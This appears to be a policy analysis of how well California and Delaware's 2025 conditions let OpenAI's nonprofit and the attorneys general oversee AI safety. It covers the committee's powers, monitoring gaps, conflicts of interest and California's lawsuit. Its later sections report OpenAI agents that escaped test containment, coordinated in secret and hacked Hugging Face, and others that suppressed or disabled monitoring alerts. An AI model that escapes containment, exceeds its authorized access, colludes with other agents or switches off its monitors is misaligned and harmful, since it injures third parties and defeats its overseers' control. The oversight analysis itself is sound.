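The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during the development of a model at the Critical threshold, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behavior. Having published this, OpenAI would have difficulty arguing that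 training is not a safety issue.

OpenAI's own terminology also undermines any claim that "deployment" means only release to the public. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, divides the process into research, "internal deployment" and "external deployment". An attorney general could cite this to argue that the committee's oversight extends to models used only by OpenAI's employees. It would be harder to argue that giving a model to employees counts as a "release", the word paragraph 11 uses for what the committee can halt.

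The committee's role before release is especially important because OpenAI's other commitments may be weaker there. In May 2026 the company published a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. Breaking it can lead to penalties under SB 53, but according to Not For Private Gain, it mostly covers models that OpenAI has released. The older policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, also covers internal use. In the new policy, OpenAI promises to keep using the older one even where it goes beyond the law. If OpenAI broke that promise for a model it used only internally, the committee might be the only body outside management with a clear right to intervene.

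To act on a training run or internal test, the committee would first have to know about it. OpenAI promised in its 2024 announcement to brief the committee on major releases, but it has not published a similar promise about training runs or internal tests. Kolter's right to receive what OpenAI Group's board receives will not help if the board does not hear about them either.

### Whether the committee has enough staff

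The committee had four part-time members in 2025. Christiano, an alignment expert, joined in September 2026, but five people with other responsibilities still cannot closely examine the work of thousands of employees. Not For Private Gain called for full-time staff and outside experts in November 2025. Ten months later, the coalition had found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to help it oversee the company.

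Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the policy organization Encode and one of the coalition's members, told the Associated Press that he was "cautiously optimistic" about the committee, particularly if it could hire staff. He said the commitments could be "a really big deal" if the directors took them seriously, but could also be "just the words on paper".

Bret Taylor's testimony in the Musk trial was not reassuring. Asked whether the nonprofit Foundation had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said OpenAI Group was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". He may only have meant that the company's engineers do the daily safety work, which is true and unavoidable. But he chairs the boards of both entities, and under the conditions the Foundation is supposed to check that work.

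Company directors generally depend on other people's expertise. An airline's directors do not have to rely entirely on their own employees, though, because government inspectors check its planes and maintenance records. No inspector from California or Delaware checks OpenAI's tests before a release. If the committee has no staff of its own, it depends heavily on OpenAI Group's safety teams, and two events in 2026 raised doubts about those teams.

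In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) says OpenAI disputed the report and said the team remained. If the newspaper was right, the committee had lost one of its main sources of evidence. Even if OpenAI was right, part-time directors would need someone to tell them whether a reorganization had made the company's tests less thorough.

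In October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just fired, wrote to the committee and two other groups. Their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, argued that safety staff see risks first and that the firings had made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They denied any wrongdoing. The letter gives only one side, and OpenAI may have had good reasons to dismiss them. But whatever the reasons, frightened employees are less likely to tell the committee that management has left something out of a briefing.

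The Foundation could easily afford its own experts, who would report to Kolter instead of to OpenAI Group's managers. Twenty specialists at $1 million a year each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned in March 2026 to spend over the next year.

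## Checking compliance in the first year

The attorneys general take no part in OpenAI's safety decisions, so they can enforce the conditions only if they learn what the company and the Foundation are doing. When the deal closed, Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", as Not For Private Gain quoted in November 2025. The California Attorney General's memorandum gives him four ways to monitor OpenAI, and the Delaware statement has matching ones.

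### What OpenAI has to tell the two states

Paragraphs 17 to 20 of the memorandum contain the monitoring terms:

- OpenAI Group must publish a report at least once a year that demonstrates its progress toward the mission.
- Members of the Foundation's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. Senior OpenAI Group staff must be available every quarter, or more often if needed. OpenAI has to give the office "timely information" about its operations.
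- The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission for OpenAI Group, a material reduction in the Class N rights or, in California's version only, moving either headquarters out of the state.
- The attorney general may hire experts to review the changes on that list, and the Foundation must pay their reasonable costs.

A notice that omits a material fact does not count as filed, so OpenAI cannot start the 21-day notice period with a vague letter and supply the missing details just before the period ends. But the notice rule covers only changes to OpenAI's corporate structure and the location of its headquarters, not the training or release of a model.

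The provision on experts has the same limit. Bonta can charge the Foundation for a banker to examine a merger, but not for a computer scientist to examine a failed safety test. Not For Private Gain (2026) identified no event in the first eleven months that required notice, so the two states probably could not charge the Foundation for any experts in that period.

The meetings are more promising because they can cover any part of OpenAI's operations, but Bonta's staff have to know what to ask. Strangely, the memorandum makes the Mission & Strategy Committee available but not the Safety and Security Committee. The staff can ask to see Kolter, but no condition requires him to attend.

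The public gains from the annual report because Delaware law does not require public benefit corporations to publish one. But paragraph 17 does not specify what the report must contain, so OpenAI Group could fill it with stories about hospitals and schools that use ChatGPT. Not For Private Gain suggested eight topics, including how often the Safety and Security Committee had delayed a model, how OpenAI informed the committee of safety incidents, and what staff and funding the committee had.

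### What the conditions leave out

The conditions do not provide for an independent monitor who would check OpenAI's compliance and report to the two states. They give the attorneys general no right to regular audits. OpenAI does not have to report safety incidents to them or publish any board or committee minutes.

If a model escaped from its test environment in April and OpenAI regained control within an hour, the company's executives might not mention it at the next quarterly meeting. Bonta could argue, probably correctly, that "timely information" about operations includes serious failures, but he would first have to hear about the escape from someone else.

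California's power to demand documents partly makes up for the missing audit right, but a subpoena usually follows bad news, while an auditor comes every year whether or not anyone suspects a problem. Both states issued subpoenas only after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July 2026. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) reported California's subpoena at the start of October, and *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026) reported Delaware's a month later.

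California was not satisfied with the response. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI supplied little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. It also says that OpenAI had "recently admitted" losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are accurate, Bonta's office had not learned even the number of incidents from the regular meetings.

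OpenAI has since given private researchers a kind of access that the conditions do not provide for. In November 2026 it announced a pilot in which four outside groups (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes rules for working on site, talking to employees and publishing results. The pilot suggests that close outside inspection is practical. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and the conditions do not require it to keep them or to send their findings to either state.

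### The first year, condition by condition

In September 2026, Not For Private Gain rated OpenAI's compliance with 20 conditions, calling five "compliant" and eight "presumed compliant". The second label is generous, because for most of those eight it means only that nobody outside has seen a breach. The table below updates the assessment to December 2026 and marks a condition as unknown if outsiders cannot check its main requirement.

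| Paragraph | Condition | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Headquarters stay in California | Met | OpenAI is still in San Francisco |
| 2 | Foundation appoints and can remove directors | Met | It still holds the Class N stock |
| 3 | Both entities have the same mission | Met | OpenAI has announced no change |
| 4 | OpenAI Group publishes the Charter | Met | The Charter was still online in September |
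| 5 | Foundation directors serve the mission | Unknown | Their deliberations are private |
| 6 | Foundation carries out its charitable purpose | Unknown | Its grants are visible, its oversight is not |
| 7 | Foundation approves six kinds of change | Unknown | No public sign of a breach |
| 8 | Mission-only rule | Unknown | The rule is in the certificate, but directors' reasons are private |
| 9 | Safety and Security Committee has a contractual approval right | Unknown | The contract is secret |
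| 10 | Committee chair stays off OpenAI Group's board | Met | Kolter is only an observer, though his access to information is unconfirmed |
| 11 | Committee can require safeguards or halt a release | Met | Kolter testified about two formal requests for delay |
| 12 | OpenAI keeps reducing risks to teenagers and others | Met | It launched ChatGPT for Teens in August |
| 13 | OpenAI Group supplies staff and resources | Unknown | The agreement is secret |
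| 14 | Second Foundation-only director | Met | Christiano joined, though California's wording is ambiguous |
| 15 | Most OpenAI Group directors are independent | Disputed | Several have business ties to OpenAI |
| 16 | Conflict policies and three independent committees | Unknown | OpenAI has not confirmed that the committees exist |
| 17 | Annual public report | Apparently not met | No report seems to have appeared |
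| 18 | Regular meetings with the attorney general | Unknown | The meetings are private |
| 19 | 21 days' notice of listed changes | Unknown | No known change has required notice |
| 21 | Annual training for shared directors | Unknown | OpenAI has not confirmed it |

Ten of the 20 results are unknown. The attorneys general can fill in some of these because, unlike the public, they know whether the meetings took place and whether OpenAI sent them the committee's contract.

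Some of the conditions OpenAI has met are very easy to meet. A new product for teenagers is enough to satisfy paragraph 12, even though child safety experts doubted it would help much and Florida's attorney general sued in June 2026 over harm to the state's residents.

The missing annual report is the clearest failure. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, so the natural deadline was a year later. Not For Private Gain had found no report by September 2026, and OpenAI Group does not appear to have published one by early December. Paragraph 17 sets no date, and OpenAI could argue that "annually" means once per calendar year, which would give it until the end of December. It could not rely on the update about the Foundation's grants that Taylor published in March, because OpenAI Group itself has to report. A delay of a few weeks would do little harm, but this is the only monitoring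 condition through which the public learns anything.

### Three new directors

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI announced that Vélez and Vince would join both boards, and it disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face intrusion. The appointments complied with the conditions, but they left the Foundation with ten directors, nine of whom also sat on OpenAI Group's board.

Christiano was appointed on 9 September, seven weeks before the deadline for a second Foundation-only director. The share of directors who serve only the Foundation has therefore risen from one in eight to two in eleven since the recapitalization.

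The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website by campaigners who had written to Bonta about the boards in May 2026, called this the "bare minimum" and suggested that OpenAI had acted for publicity after the intrusion. The first criticism is correct and the second may be, but a publicity motive wouldn't make Christiano a poor choice. OpenAI could have met the condition by appointing another banker, but it chose an alignment researcher who thinks the company is not doing enough.

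A footnote to the OpenAI Foundation's announcement says that Christiano, as a senior technical adviser, will recuse himself from "all OpenAI-related matters" and all model evaluations. This almost certainly refers to his work as an adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. But the footnote could be misread as applying to the Safety and Security Committee, where such a recusal would make him useless. Bonta or Jennings could settle the matter by asking the Foundation to confirm in writing that the recusal covers only his government work.

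### The Preparedness team

The conditions do not require OpenAI to keep a particular safety team, so disbanding its Preparedness team in the summer of 2026, which OpenAI denies doing, would not by itself have breached them. According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident*, other groups took over the team's duties.

Paragraph 9 gives the Safety and Security Committee the right to approve OpenAI Group's actions "relating to safety and security", which would seem to include closing the team that assesses catastrophic risks. If the company closed the team without asking the committee, it may have breached its contract with the Foundation, but outsiders can't tell whether it asked.

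The *OpenAI Report Card* makes OpenAI's record look worse than it is. It says OpenAI has dissolved four safety teams since the restructuring, but its own details show the closures happened over about two years, and two of the teams, Superalignment and AGI Readiness, closed in 2024. It says the Preparedness team ended just before the Hugging Face intrusion, but the Financial Times reported the team's end in August, after the intrusion. It also says the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the Safety and Security Committee properly, but paragraph 13 requires OpenAI Group to supply whatever the Foundation reasonably needs and leaves it to the Foundation to ask.

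OpenAI's neglect of the *Preparedness Framework* is easier to establish. The company had promised to review the policy at least once a year, but Not For Private Gain found in September 2026 that OpenAI had not updated it since April 2025. The policy still did not specify safeguards for models at the Critical threshold, although OpenAI had by then decided that its Astra model had critical hacking capabilities. OpenAI had announced in August that it would update the policy. The conditions do not mention the framework by name, so an attorney general who wanted to act on this would have to argue that the committee's members had overseen it carelessly.

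### Whether OpenAI dropped safety from its mission

The *OpenAI Report Card* also says that OpenAI removed safety from the nonprofit's mission as part of the restructuring. This is true of the nonprofit's tax forms, but paragraph 3 of the memorandum protects the mission "as currently codified" in the certificate of incorporation. Rewording a tax form cannot change the directors' duties to the public, and OpenAI has announced no change to the mission itself since the recapitalization.

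OpenAI's description of its goal on its tax forms has changed. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) quotes the 2016 application for tax exemption, which gave the goal as advancing "digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity as a whole. Later versions said that AI should benefit humanity "safely", but the latest omits that word.

Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability, told Fortune that neither entity's mission explicitly mentions safety, so "it will be hard to hold their boards accountable for it". The short version of the mission on the OpenAI Foundation's website, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, does leave safety out. But a director could hardly argue that an AI system that caused a catastrophe had benefited all of humanity. The conditions also refer to safety directly, in the mission-only rule and in the committee's powers. The omission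 of "safely" would hamper an attorney general mainly in closer cases, such as a release that would help millions of people and seriously harm a few thousand.

Similar alarm followed in April 2026, when Altman published new principles. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles dealt less with a future AGI and more with present-day politics than the 2018 Charter did. The conditions allow OpenAI to publish new principles as long as it keeps the Charter.

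### Conflicts of interest

Musk's lawsuit made public some of the directors' outside investments. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which links to court documents and press coverage, lists several:

- About two months after the memorandum, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a maker of AI chips. Altman, D'Angelo and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, all held shares in Cerebras.
- Altman's stake in Helion, a nuclear fusion company, is worth about $1.7 billion, and OpenAI has been negotiating to buy electricity from it.
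- Altman's stakes in roughly nine companies that do business with OpenAI are together worth more than $2 billion.
- Taylor is chief executive of Sierra, an OpenAI partner that builds chatbots with its models.

Not For Private Gain counted six directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Besides Altman, Taylor and D'Angelo, they were Ogunlesi, whose investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion data center fund, and Vélez and Vince, whose banks are OpenAI customers. A tie to a company that sells OpenAI chips or power is more worrying than a tie to a bank that uses ChatGPT, because the supplier depends on OpenAI's growth, while the bank would lose little if OpenAI delayed its next model by three months.

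The *Report Card* calls these dealings a "pattern of self-dealing", which goes further than its evidence. Holding shares in a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but to show self-dealing, an attorney general would need to know whether the shareholders took part in the decision and whether OpenAI paid too much.

OpenAI maintains that directors with ties of this kind can still be independent, and paragraph 15 leaves that judgment to OpenAI Group's board. Companies normally manage conflicts by having the affected director disclose the interest and leave the room. OpenAI could reasonably cite this practice if outsiders could check it, but it has not disclosed the details of its conflict of interest policy. A committee of the US House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the federal securities regulator to look at Altman's dealings.

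D'Angelo's Cerebras shares could directly affect safety decisions, because he was a member of the Safety and Security Committee when the recapitalization closed. If he still has both the seat and the shares, he could lose money by voting to halt a model, since OpenAI would need fewer new chips. The mission-only rule forbids him to consider this, but no condition requires him to sell the shares or abstain, and only he would know what had influenced his vote. The attorneys general could have barred members of this one committee from holding shares in OpenAI's major suppliers, which would have been a small sacrifice for a few wealthy people.

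### Five signs of good faith

In November 2025, Not For Private Gain set five tests for whether OpenAI would take its new structure seriously. The tests go beyond the states' conditions, so OpenAI can fail them without breaking any promise to the states.

OpenAI has clearly passed one of the tests by appointing a new Foundation director with relevant expertise. Outsiders have almost no evidence on another test, which is whether the directors who sit on both boards keep their two roles separate.

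The other three results are poor. The coalition wanted the Foundation to appoint an independent chief executive, but the Foundation had none by September 2026. The Safety and Security Committee still seemed to have no staff of its own, since the full-time employees the Foundation began hiring in March appear to work on grants and general operations. OpenAI had not published the documents on the warrant and the committee's powers, or a plan for keeping the Charter's promise to assist a competitor.

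### Whether the two offices can do the job

Much of the checking requires no knowledge of AI. A lawyer could find out in an afternoon whether OpenAI Group has set up its three committees, trained its shared directors and published its annual report. If the attorneys general still do not know after a year, a lack of technical expertise would not explain it.

Judging OpenAI's safety decisions is much harder. To find out whether directors put the mission first when they approved a model, someone has to understand what the tests showed and could have missed, and how much safer another month of work would have made the model.

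The California Department of Justice has many lawyers. It reported nearly 6,000 authorized positions (California Department of Justice, 2025), although these include police officers and office staff as well as attorneys and auditors. Eight lawyers besides Bonta put their names to the complaint against OpenAI. According to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026), Bonta said in February 2026 that he was creating a program for AI oversight and "beefing up" the office's expertise, and he also said the state had told OpenAI of its "ongoing interest" in the safety of the company's products.

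The program's budget and staffing are less certain. SB 69 would have required the attorney general to set up a team with technical staff and report on its work every year, but a legislative committee held the bill back in August 2025, according to CalMatters. The department estimated the cost at $3.8 million in the first year and $7 million in the second, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. That would pay for a useful team, but the team would have to cover every AI company and every kind of harm, from discrimination to sexualized images. The best candidates could also earn far more at the companies they would be investigating.

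Jennings could hire outside AI specialists, as she hired Moelis to review the recapitalization, and the two offices could share them. But under the conditions, the states would have to pay for any specialist who examined a safety incident rather than a transaction. Extending paragraph 20 to safety incidents would fix this. Even $10 million a year for experts would be less than 0.01% of the Foundation's assets.

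## The 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and the states' response

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally reached the internet and, without OpenAI's authorization, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had found a way to exchange messages, and around 700 of them took part in the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI took about a week to realize that its models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had announced the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement.

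OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, nine months after the recapitalization, and later called the incident a potential "warning shot" about losing control of AI. The incident was the first serious test of the conditions. They are weakest during internal testing, when this incident occurred, because the Safety and Security Committee's clearest power is to halt a model's release.

### Two months of warnings

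The attack took a weekend, but OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble since May. The dates below come from Not For Private Gain's account, which relies mostly on OpenAI's own disclosures:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff saw or decided |
|---|---|
| May | A team noticed agents from separate tests communicating, but did not understand the significance |
| 27 June | Staff linked suspicious activity to a test and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
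| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server |
| 7 July | OpenAI had patched the server and resumed its tests of hacking ability |

OpenAI has also acknowledged that the systems it uses to monitor models' reasoning did not run on these tests.

Not For Private Gain argues that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable, and that the Foundation must answer for it. The coalition says the conditions cover exactly the kinds of decisions OpenAI's employees made about these tests, and that those decisions fall in the one area where "total nonprofit control survived the restructuring".

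The coalition is right that the decision to resume hacking tests three days after the agents crashed a server falls under any sensible definition of "safety and security". It is less clear that anyone broke the mission-only rule, which the coalition rates as "potentially noncompliant", because the rule does not bind employees, who seem to have made these decisions. OpenAI Group's directors would have broken it if they had heard about the crash and let the tests continue because a delay would upset investors, but there is no public evidence that they discussed the matter.

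The contract that gives the committee its approval right is more promising for an attorney general. If it covers internal tests and OpenAI resumed on 7 July without asking the committee, OpenAI probably breached it. If it covers only releases, OpenAI may have kept all its promises, and the two attorneys general accepted a safety condition that did not cover OpenAI's most dangerous known activity of the year.

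Bonta should already know which of these is true, because OpenAI had to send him the contract.

### What the committee knew

Kolter's testimony about the committee's two formal requests for delay was encouraging, but it concerned finished models awaiting release. A committee can be strict about releases without knowing what is going wrong in a test. Kolter testified on 12 May 2026, the same day that, according to OpenAI's researchers, the agents started using their message board.

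After the intrusion, OpenAI announced that the committee would oversee its investigation. Not For Private Gain thought this was appropriate but doubted that part-time directors without their own staff could do it well. In September the coalition still did not know whether the committee had played any part in the events before the attack or had been told about the earlier failures to contain the agents.

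This makes the committee an awkward choice to oversee the investigation. Outsiders can't tell whether its members knew about the problems in June. If they did, they would be overseeing an inquiry into their own decisions. Otherwise, the inquiry should cover why the company's reporting failed, and the committee could reasonably lead that part.

METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study AI risks, published an independent investigation on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They examined the agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration. There seems to be no comparable public account of what OpenAI's directors knew and when. An attorney general would need that information for a case about the directors' duties.

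It would be unfair to blame the committee for failing to stop something that OpenAI's own security staff had not recognized. But the conditions were supposed to give the public a second safeguard in case the company's staff made a mistake. That safeguard works only if someone tells the committee about a containment failure while it still looks minor.

### OpenAI's pauses and safety cases

OpenAI slowed down twice after the intrusion. In August it imposed stricter security on work with Astra, a model it thought might have critical hacking abilities, and paused many training and testing jobs until they met the new standard. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August. Not For Private Gain welcomed the precautions but complained that OpenAI was improvising them, because it had not updated its *Preparedness Framework* in time.

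The second pause began on 20 September, when OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after another failure, in which a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and ended it on 1 October, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of California's later complaint against the company. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

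OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. Engineers have long used them for systems such as nuclear plants and railways. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release.

These changes go well beyond what the conditions clearly require. They could also help the attorneys general, whose conditions do not require the Safety and Security Committee to record its reasons. If a future test goes wrong, an investigator could ask for the safety case and check who approved it, what evidence they had and which warnings they left out.

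But OpenAI adopted these measures itself and can weaken them without telling either state, unless doing so counts as a material change to the committee's authority. The attorneys general should find out whether the committee ordered the September pause or merely heard about it. If it gave the order and management obeyed, OpenAI would find it much harder to argue later that the committee has no power over training.

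### The states investigate

The first joint response came in August, when a coalition of 15 states demanded transparency and accountability from OpenAI. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Dave Sunday, joined the coalition. His announcement, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, said OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, although the company had been testing its models internally. Pennsylvania has no role under the conditions, so Sunday has to rely on general laws that apply to any company. Alabama's attorney general went further than a letter and subpoenaed OpenAI.

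Bonta announced a formal investigation in early September and said that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report, connects the investigation to the agreement Bonta had signed with OpenAI a year earlier. Bonta also said he was watching whether the wider AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights. He did not list charity law, but this is weak evidence about his plans for OpenAI, since charity law does not apply to most of the industry.

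Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September. It concerned "incidents resulting from the operations of OpenAI" and its models, not only the attack on Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Duball also noted reports from a day earlier that the Federal Trade Commission was likely to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers.

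Delaware's subpoena became public when Baker reported it on 2 November. Jennings has a particularly strong claim to information about the directors' conduct, because Delaware law defines their duties and she represents the Foundation's beneficiaries. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Depending on what she learns, she could pursue the directors, bring a consumer protection case or conclude that OpenAI has done enough.

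California took 10 weeks from OpenAI's disclosure to serve its September subpoena and 17 weeks to sue. That is quick for a state investigation, since Bonta's office tells charities to expect an audit to take at least six months. But AI development moves faster, and OpenAI had restarted its largest training run before California announced a formal investigation.

### California's complaint

On 16 November 2026, Bonta sued the Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court. A year earlier, he had said that the concessions he had obtained would ensure OpenAI prioritized safety. His newsletter now accused it of putting "growth and speed ahead of safety", as quoted in The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

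The complaint has two legal grounds. The first is California's Unfair Competition Law (Business and Professions Code section 17200), which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices and protects consumers as well as competitors. The second is public nuisance (Civil Code section 3494). A public nuisance is something that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community, such as a factory that pollutes a town's air. Public officials can ask a court to order the person responsible to end the nuisance.

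California Attorney General Bonta argues that OpenAI deceived the public when it said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. He alleges that the company deliberately left out or removed safeguards during training and experiments, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint also alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that its own *Preparedness Framework* called for.

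For the nuisance claim, the state must also show that the danger extends beyond Hugging Face. It cites other attacks by OpenAI's agents, including one on a foreign government's health database, and OpenAI's admission that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these incidents may have been less serious than the July attack, and OpenAI may have contained some within minutes. The state says it cannot assess them properly because OpenAI refused to provide detailed information about all of them.

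OpenAI could argue that it has since fixed the problem, which would weaken the case for ordering it to remove a nuisance. Bonta seems to have anticipated this. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta also cited OpenAI's October disclosure that agents in internal use had suppressed monitoring alerts and disabled monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

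According to the complaint, current and former OpenAI employees have warned of a "meaningful risk" of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Christiano, a former employee, used almost the same words when he joined the Foundation's board in September, so California may be using a Foundation director's warning as evidence against the Foundation. That would be a little unfair to Christiano, who joined after the attack and wants OpenAI to be more careful. But the Foundation would then find it hard to argue that the state is exaggerating the danger.

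### OpenAI's response

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the lawsuit appeared to single out his company for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office.

Not For Private Gain notes that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that organizations that test AI models, such as METR, have told Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

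Similar incidents at other companies do not excuse OpenAI's, which was arguably the worst. Not For Private Gain attributes the Anthropic and Meta incidents to a vendor's mistakes in setting up the tests, whereas OpenAI's agents defeated the company's own containment, coordinated with each other on a large scale and affected the training of a model still in development. OpenAI also handled early warnings badly.

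Pusateri's claim about constructive engagement is harder to assess. The state alleges that OpenAI "failed to substantially comply" with the September subpoena, according to Headwaters Wire. Companies often negotiate over the scope of a subpoena, and some of what Bonta wants could help hackers if it leaked. That risk might justify redacting technical details or agreeing on confidential access, but it would not justify refusing to tell him what the 80 incidents were.

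OpenAI does not appear to have filed a response in court by early December. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### What California could win

Bonta wants an injunction, civil penalties, an order to end the alleged nuisance, and an order making OpenAI give up profits from its risky practices. The penalties could be anything from trivial to enormous. Headwaters Wire puts them at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and the judge would have to decide what counts as a violation. Assuming that both defendants were liable for every violation, the totals might be:

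| What the court counts as one violation | Number | Total penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Each loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each action by the agents in the Hugging Face attack | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer whom OpenAI misled (hypothetical number) | 1 million | $5 billion |

The first amount would be trivial for OpenAI. Even $88 million is less than 0.01% of the $1.25 trillion at which investors reportedly valued the company in November. An order to give up profits could cost more, but OpenAI earned nothing directly by letting agents attack Hugging Face, so the state would have to show how much of OpenAI's later revenue came from cutting corners in tests.

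Any penalty against the Foundation would also come out of charitable assets. Bonta normally protects those assets from misuse, but here he is asking a court to take some of them. If the court finds both defendants liable, it would make more sense for OpenAI Group to pay, since it ran the tests. The Foundation would still lose a little through its shares in the company.

The injunction is the most valuable remedy for safety. A judge could order OpenAI to monitor every test of a model with advanced hacking abilities, report containment failures to the state within days, and pay for an outside inspector. The memorandum contains none of these requirements. Because the Foundation is a defendant, the judge could also require the Safety and Security Committee to review such tests in advance. That may be one reason California sued the Foundation as well as the company, although the opening pages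 of the complaint refer to both as "OpenAI" without separating their roles.

Courts are usually reluctant to design a company's technical procedures, and a judge whose experience is in contract and injury cases will not know how to contain 1,200 AI agents. A settlement could be more detailed than a court order because experts from both sides could help write it. It could also fix some of the omissions in the 2025 conditions, and OpenAI would have an incentive to agree if it wanted to resolve the case before going public.

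### Why California used consumer law

In their September 2025 letter, which MLex quoted, Bonta and Jennings based their safety demands on OpenAI's charitable mission. Fourteen months later, Bonta brought his first lawsuit over OpenAI's safety practices on grounds that are not specific to charities. The complaint's caption cites only the unfair competition and nuisance laws, and its opening pages do not mention the memorandum.

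Charity law could still play a role in the case. Section 17200 covers "unlawful" practices, so the state can rely on violations of other laws. In principle, Bonta could argue that the Foundation acted unlawfully by failing to supervise OpenAI Group. But the complaint's opening allegations concern deception and danger to the public, and they would be much the same if OpenAI had never been a charity.

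So far, California's special authority over the Foundation has not produced a noticeably different kind of lawsuit. Florida has no special agreement with OpenAI, but its attorney general sued in June 2026 over ChatGPT's alleged harms to users on grounds similar to California's, including deceptive trade practices and public nuisance. He also named Altman as a defendant and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). By the time California sued, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over harm to users, by Boone's count.

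Bonta has not publicly explained his choice of claims, but the most likely reason is that consumer-law claims are easier to prove. Under charity law, he would need evidence of what the Foundation's directors knew and why they failed to act, and OpenAI has apparently given him very little of that. Under the Unfair Competition Law, he can compare OpenAI's public assurances with what happened in its tests. He does not have to show that a director was disloyal or careless, or that any Californian lost money.

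The uncertain wording of the conditions may also have discouraged him. OpenAI could argue that the committee's approval right covers only releases, and the state could lose its first case on the memorandum over a phrase its own lawyers had accepted. A claim under the Unfair Competition Law does not depend on whether an internal test counts as "deployment".

Bonta may also be keeping a charity claim in reserve. A lawsuit lets the state demand documents and question witnesses under a judge's supervision, which is harder to resist than an investigative subpoena. If the evidence shows that directors ignored warnings about the agents, he could add claims against them or share what he learns with Jennings, subject to any confidentiality order. Elizabeth Kim, who signed the memorandum for California, is not among the eight lawyers listed with Bonta on the complaint, so a different team may also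 have brought the kind of case it knows best.

The choice of consumer law has an advantage for AI safety, because it covers every developer that does business in California. On 12 November, four days before Bonta sued, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Their suit, Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), cites reports that several of these companies were investigating thousands of possible cyberattacks and other losses of control. One of the groups' lawyers, Tyler Whitmer, also helped to write Not For Private Gain's reports on the conditions. He and his colleagues could not have brought a charity case against Anthropic or Meta, and only an attorney general could normally bring one against the Foundation.

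Unlike Bonta, private plaintiffs generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the unfair practice, which may be difficult for an advocacy group that no AI agent has attacked. But if Bonta wins, he could use the same reasoning against OpenAI's competitors.

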